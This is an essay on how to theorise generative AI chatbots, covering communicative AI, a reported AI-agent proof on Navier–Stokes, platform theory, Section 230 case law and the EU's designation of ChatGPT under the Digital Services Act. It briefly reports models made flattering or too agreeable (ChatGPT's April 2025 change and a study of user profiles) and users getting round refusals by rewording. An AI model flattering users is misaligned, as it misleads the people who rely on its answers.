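Esposito's categories are also harder to apply to current products. In a note, she defines "chatbot" as a model limited to its training data, and she acknowledges that several chatbots now have retrieval built in. One conversation with ChatGPT may therefore include an answer based only on training data, followed by one based on web pages. The user moves between the two forms of communication without choosing to, and may notice only that some answers have links.

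### Communicative AI

Andreas Hepp, Wiebke Loosen and their co-authors proposed a broader category, "communicative AI", in 2023. It covers systems whose main purpose is to automate communication, and which are embedded in digital infrastructures and closely tied to what people do. Besides chatbots, it includes voice assistants, automated social media accounts and software that writes news reports. A program that turns a football result into a three-paragraph report counts, even though nobody converses with it.

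This definition does not require deciding whether the machine is a partner. It also includes the companies and editors around the system, whom an analysis of only a user and a chatbot can miss. For example, a newspaper that publishes the automated football report remains responsible for it. But the category is too broad to explain why a reader might attribute that report to the newspaper and a chatbot's answer to the chatbot.

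Lungu (2025) goes further than Esposito, arguing in *Large Language Models as Revolutionary Media Objects* that language models displace the human subject from the production of speech. Older theories of language assumed that a person produced every utterance, and a chatbot's reply does not fit that assumption. The argument is conceptual, and "displace" overstates the change. No person composes the individual sentence, but people wrote the training text, rated earlier replies and typed the prompt.

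### A proof that was not in the archive

A mathematical result announced in September 2026 was a hard test of the claim that models mainly give access to existing knowledge. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started work, exchanging 2.7 million messages in the process. Another model then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that the program Lean could check step by step.

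No web page contained this proof, so the agents cannot have retrieved it. The result also counts heavily against Shalizi's 2025 statement that language models "aren't reasoning systems, or planning systems, or anything of that sort". A long proof fails if any necessary step is wrong, so text that merely sounds like mathematics would not have been enough.

Defenders of the archive view can reply that the archive helped the agents a great deal. The agents could read a stored copy of the Internet. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* credits the approach, smooth forcing, to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine, Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation pioneered methods that did not rely on computers, when most researchers in the field were using computer simulations.

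But human mathematicians also build on earlier methods. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were using Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas that same summer, and nobody would describe their work as information retrieval. If a discovery counts as a use of the archive because it depends on earlier work, then so does nearly all of mathematics, and the phrase doesn't describe anything particular to AI.

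Shalizi offers a subtler version, drawing on the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals, and intellect, the stock of methods and conventions that a community has built up. Shalizi argues that a model gives people access to intellect without supplying intelligence. If so, the proof could show how much a field's accumulated methods can achieve when something applies them tirelessly. That may be true, but choosing which method to apply, and adapting it to a problem no one had solved, is a large part of what people usually mean by a mathematician's intelligence.

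More contentiously, the archive may have included drafts that Buckmaster had been putting into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but calls such an influence unlikely. If the drafts did have an effect, they would be a striking case of the hidden relationship with authors that Farrell and Shalizi describe. But they could hardly have supplied the finished proof, because the pair's result at that point concerned the Euler equations, a simpler case without friction.

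A better reply is based on how OpenAI organised the work. Staff chose the problem after hearing a rumour, gave different versions of it to separate groups of agents, and moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to other groups. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts, who compared this role to a bumblebee's, "cross-pollinating across different groups". A body of 10,000 workers that divides up tasks, sends messages and reports to managers looks much like a bureaucracy.

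Shalizi tells a story that illustrates this reply. In January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to try out one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. Simon gave instruction cards to his wife, his three children and some graduate students, and each of them acted as one part of the program. Together they proved the theorems without anyone needing to understand the whole procedure. An organisation can therefore find a proof that none of its members could have found alone.

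This preserves the idea that AI is a social technology, but only by giving up the idea that such a technology merely passes on what people already know. Shalizi noted in 2025 that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things no individual could. He added that if large models could do the same, he had no idea what they might achieve.

Finally, defenders can limit their claim to the models that Farrell and colleagues described in their 2025 article. Farrell and colleagues allowed that future systems might be more like intelligent agents, and OpenAI's could be one of them. The article would then still be accurate about the earlier models, but it would apply to fewer and fewer of the systems people use, since companies now sell models that work much like OpenAI's on smaller tasks.

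Esposito's account fits the proof better, because she already expects replies that no human has formulated. But her explanation of where such replies get their intelligence has the same problem as the archive view, since neither the people who wrote the training text nor those who wrote the prompts had the solution. Her main claim does not depend on that explanation.

The proof refutes the strong version of the archive view, that models can only rearrange what people have written. It does not refute a weaker version for everyday questions. When someone asks a model about a dishwasher, the useful part of the answer almost certainly comes from people who have repaired one.

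### Testing an analogy on search

Comparisons with print or markets can be right about one feature of AI and wrong about another. To check them, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) ask in *AI is (not) the new* where in human practice a technology intervenes, and by what principle and mechanism it organises knowledge there. They also separate structural effects, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices. For example, the printing press had the structural effect of making it possible to produce thousands of identical copies wherever anyone used it. Its part in splitting the Catholic Church was contingent, because it happened only because translators and local princes took advantage of the press.

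The claim that "AI is the new search engine" can be tested this way. Both technologies intervene where people look for information, but they organise it differently:

| System | Principle | Mechanism | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card catalogue | Pointing | Cards filed by author or subject | The location of a book |
| Search engine | Pointing | Index and ranking | Links to pages |
| Chatbot without retrieval | Inference | Next-token prediction | An answer without a source |
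| Answer engine | Inference, with some pointing | Retrieval, then next-token prediction | An answer, usually with links |

A search engine points readers to sources as a card catalogue does, only faster, whereas a chatbot infers an answer. Esposito's change from communicating through a system to communicating with one occurs at the same point. Qadri and colleagues consider the loss of sources structural, because the model blends patterns from many texts before it writes. They argue that retrieval makes the loss partial, but that readers still see a rewritten version first. In that version, a sentence from a research article and one from a forum can appear in the same style.

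Rida Qadri and her co-authors recognise that the line between structural and contingent effects can be disputed. A model's opacity might follow from its mechanism, or from companies' decisions not to publish their training data or pay for better tools to inspect it. Work on influence functions suggests that some of the connection to sources survives training and that researchers could recover it. The claim that users passively receive finished answers is also too sweeping, since people can ask follow-up questions, request opposing views or open the links. How often they do so has to be observed and cannot be derived from the framework.

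If the loss of sources is structural, adding links afterwards will not fully repair it. Qadri and colleagues therefore suggest designs in which a model may only query and summarise a fixed database that outsiders can audit. That would suit a hospital, where a doctor needs to know which study supports a dose. Applying the restriction everywhere would have greater drawbacks, because a model limited to what its sources already contain could not have produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

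## The dispute since 2024 over whether generative AI should be studied as a platform

Burkhardt and Rieder claim that foundation models are platforms in an economic sense as well as a programming one. People who build on a model by prompting it come to depend on the company that owns it, much as game developers once depended on Facebook. Other scholars mostly accept this but disagree about whether "platform" is the best word, since it draws attention to some kinds of power and away from others. The word also matters in law, because laws about platforms give companies both duties and protections.

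### Building on someone else's model

A firm that wants software to sort customer complaints can now prompt another company's model instead of training its own. Sarah Burkhardt and Bernhard Rieder argue that this moves most of the cost to the model's owner, who then needs many customers to recover it. If training costs $100 million, the cost per customer is $1 million with 100 customers and $1,000 with 100,000. The company with the most customers can therefore charge the least, while a new competitor has to raise the full $100 million before it has any customers.

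Burkhardt and Rieder also expect customers to find it hard to leave. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, and firms that rent models may stop employing people who could build one. A model's owner can change or withdraw it, raise its price or copy a customer's successful product. Burkhardt and Rieder connect this dependence to platformization and conclude that prompting strengthens the dominance of the largest technology companies.

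Burkhardt and Rieder's prediction of dependence has held up better than their prediction of monopoly. OpenAI and Anthropic were far smaller than Google or Microsoft when the two were writing, and both have become leading suppliers of models. But they run those models largely in bigger companies' data centres, and much of the $13 billion Microsoft had reportedly invested in OpenAI by 2023 came as computing credits. Prompts may also be easier to move between models than Burkhardt and Rieder suggest, since an instruction like "sort these complaints by urgency" works with any recent model.

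Customers can also run a model themselves if its developer has released it. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, enthusiasts were soon running versions of it on laptops. Burkhardt and Rieder point out that Meta had still paid for the original training, and that serving millions of people takes far more computing power than a laptop has. The option is therefore more useful to customers with fewer users, such as a hospital that wants a model for its own staff.

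### Chatbots as media and as intermediaries

In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) is more concerned with public debate than with markets. He groups search engines, social media and generative AI as "digital media platforms" because all of them select or produce information by algorithm, rely on huge amounts of data, and belong mostly to a few global companies. They also let information bypass the editors and broadcasters who used to apply local standards. Abiri thinks talk of an AI revolution has encouraged lawmakers to treat generative AI as an unpredictable hazard, when they could be applying what they learned from having regulated social media too late.

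Abiri mainly criticizes risk-based regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do. He accepts that this approach can address measurable harms such as discrimination, but doubts that it can give people media they have reason to trust. Companies often earn more from holding attention than from being accurate, and a global company may know little about the communities that use its service. His remedies, which come from the debate over social media, include changing companies' immunity from lawsuits, increasing competition, legally requiring companies to protect users' interests, and involving local groups in writing content rules.

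A defender of the AI Act could answer that similar businesses can have different effects. Abiri expects personalised chatbots to create narrower echo chambers than social media, but a chatbot can also present the other side of an argument when someone asks for it. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, user profiles made models too agreeable, which gives his worry some support. People also use these models for much that isn't media, such as writing software. Abiri therefore has a better case for adding media law to risk regulation than for replacing risk regulation with media law.

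In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) prefers the broader category of "algorithmic intermediaries" to that of platforms. These are computer systems that carry communication or action between people and can adjust what they do as people interact. They include Facebook, ChatGPT and the software that monitors workers in Amazon's warehouses, though that software is arguably not a platform.

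Lazar distinguishes three ways in which such systems affect power. Their owners gain power over users and can, for example, make a seller's products hard to find. Some users gain power over others, as when a group uses a social network to harass someone. Over time, the systems also change institutions such as markets and public debate. Lazar thinks many, perhaps most, online harms come from what other users do with the power a system gives them, although critics often concentrate on the owners.

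Lazar applies this to alignment, the effort to make AI models act in line with human values. When a company trains a model to refuse certain requests, it removes an option instead of forbidding it. Lazar compares this to Meta's virtual world, where the software keeps users' avatars apart to make groping impossible. Someone who breaks a rule can argue afterwards, perhaps in court, that the rule was unfair, but someone whose option has been removed never gets that chance. Lazar asks whether companies use this power for good ends, through legitimate procedures, and with the authority to do so, but he does not want to abolish it.

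When only one person is in a conversation with a chatbot, it is less obvious whom the chatbot mediates between. Lazar argues that a relation between a person and a bot is, so far, really a relation with the people who designed or deployed the bot. His category of intermediary fits more naturally when someone has a chatbot write a letter or summarise a colleague's emails, because the chatbot is then between two people. Lazar excludes systems that only help someone make a decision, such as a model that advises a judge on bail, so the same model could be an intermediary in one use but not in another. Chatbots also remove options only partially, since people can often get round a refusal by rewording the request or trying another company's model.

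### Power before the product exists

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who was acting head of the White House science office under President Biden, accepts that ChatGPT is a platform but objects to the emphasis on platforms. "ChatGPT is a platform. That may be the least important thing about it," she wrote in a 2026 essay in the journal *Social Media + Society*. OpenAI lets developers connect their software to its models and runs a store for custom versions of ChatGPT. Researchers already know how to study such arrangements, and Nelson worries that this familiarity will keep their attention on the product.

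In her view, the decisive power lies with the companies and officials who shape AI long before anyone types a prompt. Advanced chips come from a few manufacturers, above all the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, and Nvidia dominates the market for the processors that AI developers use. Making and running these chips takes minerals, energy and water. The US government decides which countries may buy the best chips, and its immigration policy affects who can come to work on AI.

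Nelson calls the resulting lack of democratic control "structured absence". Governments and companies make plenty of rules for AI, she argues, but the public has few places to challenge them. With social media, people could at least name a company's chief executive, demand testimony under oath and contest a published policy. She therefore distinguishes governance, or how to regulate a technology, from authorization, or who has the standing to decide. Communities enter AI systems as sources of training data, subjects of automated decisions and low-paid workers, on terms they often can't see. Nelson wants new public institutions with investigative and legal authority, and thinks more advisory boards would not be enough.

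Platform scholars could reply that they have not ignored physical infrastructure. Plantin wrote about technology companies' data centres and undersea cables in 2020. Nelson's stronger point is that shortages matter more now, because a government that withholds chips can stop a company from training a leading model, while a social network could start on a few ordinary servers. But control of chips does not determine what a chatbot tells people. OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering in April 2025 and reversed the change within days, without needing different hardware, so someone who studied only the supply chain would have missed it.

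Nelson's claim about authorization also needs more argument where elected governments made the decisions. Officials who answer to a president set export controls, and Congress can change the underlying law. She could respond that voters have almost no influence over such technical rules. That is plausible, but the same is true of many rules for banks and medicines.

### From what people see to what they say

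The preprint *From the Platform Society to the AI Society* also argues that generative AI breaks with platforms, but describes the break as a change in what companies control. Platforms exercise power by deciding what is visible, whereas the makers of generative AI influence "what can be said, thought, and imagined". The preprint calls this a move from data politics to alignment politics. It also argues that AI grows out of platforms that depend on rent but changes the monopolies behind that rent, and warns that researchers are coming to rely on private companies' models to produce knowledge.

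A feed can hide a joke about a politician after someone has posted it, but a chatbot can decline to help write the joke, or suggest a milder version that the writer accepts without thinking of a sharper one. ChatGPT had a similar effect when it added details such as a picnic to requests for pictures of a "family", since many users never saw the rewritten prompt.

Platforms have always affected what people say. Twitter's original limit of 140 characters changed how people wrote, and moderators delete posts as well as hide them. When a chatbot refuses to write a joke, people can still write it themselves. The claim that generative AI changes how people think is the hardest to establish, because a person may accept a model's wording to save time and go on thinking as before. To test it, researchers would have to compare the ideas of people who write with and without a model, preferably over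 months.

In *Synthetic Sociality* (2026), Ana Dodik and Moira Weigel argue that generative models automate "social doing", a set of human social abilities that goes beyond intellectual work. In their account, platforms first turned social life into a commodity, which produced the data that made generative models possible. Companies now use those models to supply some of that social life themselves. Dodik and Weigel distinguish models that substitute for a relationship from models that mediate one. A chatbot is a substitute when someone turns to it for comfort after a quarrel, and a mediator when someone asks it to draft an apology.

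They describe this as the privatisation of the social fabric. Private companies have long owned cafés, telephone lines and social networks, but a company that trains a companion chatbot also supplies the companion and decides how it behaves. It is less certain how much human contact such chatbots replace. If a lonely person who talks to one at night had nobody else to call, the conversation adds to that person's social life, at least that night. A teenager who confides in a chatbot and stops telling friends about problems has lost something, but counting messages would not distinguish the two cases.

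### Hosting, recommending and generating in US law

American courts face a narrower version of this dispute, because a company's liability can depend on whether harmful words were its own or someone else's. The main statute is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. A year earlier, a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress did not want to discourage moderation, so Section 230 bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider", meaning anyone else responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A service that helps create unlawful material can lose this protection. The protection does not apply to federal crimes or intellectual property claims, so copyright complaints about users'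 posts follow the separate rules YouTube relied on against Viacom.

Hosting is the easiest case. In 1995 someone posted fake advertisements on America Online, with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, for T-shirts mocking the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing. Strangers flooded him with abusive calls. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that he could not sue the company for being slow to remove the posts, even though he had told it about them.

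A service can lose immunity because of its design. Roommates.com required people looking for a shared home to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter listings. In 2008 an appeals court held that the company had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content, but was still immune for what users wrote in an open comments box. Losing immunity only means that a court can consider the claim, and the company won four years later because the court decided that the housing laws did not apply to choosing a roommate.

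Search engines can be protected from liability even when their software edits text. Colin O'Kroley sued Google for $19.2 trillion after a search for his name showed a preview that joined the end of an entry about a child-indecency case to the name of his own, unrelated lawsuit. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), an appeals court ruled for Google because the words came from someone else's page, and shortening them did not make Google their author.

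Courts disagree more about recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks argued that Facebook's algorithms had helped the group find supporters. Two of the three judges held that arranging other people's content is part of publishing it, so Section 230 applied. The third thought that a friend suggestion was a message from Facebook itself, which is close to van Dijck's argument about "people you may know". The Supreme Court heard a similar case about YouTube, *Gonzalez v. Google*, but decided it in 2023 without interpreting Section 230.

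In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court sided with the mother of a ten-year-old girl who had died after trying a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. That summer, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had suggested that a company expresses itself when it compiles a feed, a view that helps companies resist state laws on moderation. The appeals court reasoned that if the feed is TikTok's own expression, it is not someone else's information. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), however, a different appeals court held that Section 230 blocked the claims of a woman whose father was one of the churchgoers Dylann Roof murdered in Charleston. She had argued that Facebook's ranking helped to radicalise Roof.

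Model-generated text is harder to fit within the protection. In the *Gonzalez* argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that generates poetry or polemics does more than select or digest content, and so would not be protected. The politicians who wrote Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it was not meant for generative AI. A company could argue that its model only recombines other people's text at the user's request, much as Google's preview did. But the phrase "in whole or in part" makes that argument difficult, because the company trained the model that produced the words.

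Two lawsuits ended without settling the point. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim, in response to a journalist, that he had been accused of embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users about errors. In the other case, a mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida let most of her suit proceed in 2025. The judge treated the app as a product for some claims and was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that its output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

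Answer engines fall between the search preview in O'Kroley and the chatbot in Walters. If an AI Overview repeats a sentence from a forum, Google can say that the forum user supplied it. If the overview makes a claim that none of its cited pages contains, Google cannot attribute the claim to anyone else. If Section 230 does not cover text that models generate, Abiri's proposal to reform immunity would put pressure on social media companies but have little effect on the makers of chatbots.

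### How the European Union classified ChatGPT

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services according to what they do with information. An online platform stores information at a user's request and makes it available to the public. A search engine lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The European Commission can impose stricter duties on a platform or search engine once it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU.

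Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argued before the Commission's decision that ChatGPT is a hybrid. Their analysis takes its functions separately:

| Part of ChatGPT | Closest category | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that use web search | Search engine | The user receives a written answer, not just links |
| Answers from training alone | Search engine, by analogy | The model searches no websites |
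| Stored prompts | Hosting service | Other people normally cannot see them |
| Public custom GPTs | Online platform | Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use them |

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT to which a paying user has added instructions and documents. Its creator can share it with everyone else on the service, so it is fairly ordinary user-generated content. Toni Lorente and Kathrin Gardhouse have a weaker case for treating answers that rely on training alone as search. They compare the patterns in a trained model to a search index, since both help to answer open questions. But an index records which page contains what, and a model mostly loses that information in training. By their reasoning, an offline encyclopedia that answered questions would also be close to a search engine.

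Other lawyers doubted that ChatGPT fitted the DSA at all. Philipp Hacker and colleagues had argued in 2023 that a large generative model is not a hosting service, because the model, not the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for ChatGPT's answers but base their case on prompts and custom GPTs. Joan Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, also saw a practical problem, since a social network can publish its content policy as a list of rules but much of a chatbot's policy exists only in its technical design.

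On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", and Reddit and the gaming service Roblox "very large online platforms". According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, ChatGPT was the first generative AI service subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’ under DSA* (2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had hoped to finish the process by the end of March. ChatGPT was clearly large enough to qualify, since its search function alone had 159.1 million users in the EU.

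In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission gives the three services until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, so these did not yet apply in early December 2026. The companies will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, children, health and fundamental rights, and could face fines of up to 6 percent of their global revenue.

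How far this extends to ordinary conversation is disputed. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) explains that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should now fall under the act, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. This distinction will be hard to apply because ChatGPT can start a search without being asked, even halfway through a conversation.

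In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine (2026) see more room for the regulators. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function may count as one. Their argument is reasonable, since a language model writes the answer whether or not it has searched. But the Commission has left out comparable functions before. Its designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not the private messages.

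Stan also argues that the platform label would have helped OpenAI, because platform law generally shields companies from liability for what users upload. This probably overstates the label's effect. The DSA's protection for hosts applies to information that users provide, and calling ChatGPT a platform would not have changed who provides its answers. In a case about eBay, the EU's highest court also held that a company can lose a host's protection if it gives up its neutral position, for instance by promoting users' offers. The label would have given OpenAI an argument to try in court, but hardly dependable protection.

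The classification depends on both the model and the service built around it. X's chatbot Grok was already being investigated under the same act, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Grok is part of a social network that the Commission designated as a very large platform in 2023, so the rules for platforms can apply to it as part of that network.

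The designation supplies some of the public scrutiny that Nelson finds missing. OpenAI will have to submit to independent audits, publish a record of its advertisements and give approved researchers data for studies of systemic risks. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to data to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites. Other researchers may collect a service's publicly accessible data, but they will probably get less from ChatGPT than from Reddit, because most chatbot replies are visible only to the person who asked.

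None of these duties affects who can buy chips, and the DSA does little about the market power that worries Burkhardt and Rieder. Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, addresses that power by placing limits on very powerful companies it calls "gatekeepers". The act covers search engines but has no category for generative AI, so Vermeulen and Lemoine think the search label makes it easier to imagine OpenAI as a gatekeeper one day. For now, the label could also help OpenAI compete. Search Engine Journal reports that, under a July 2026 decision, chatbots that meet the act's definition of a search engine can qualify for access to Google's search data.
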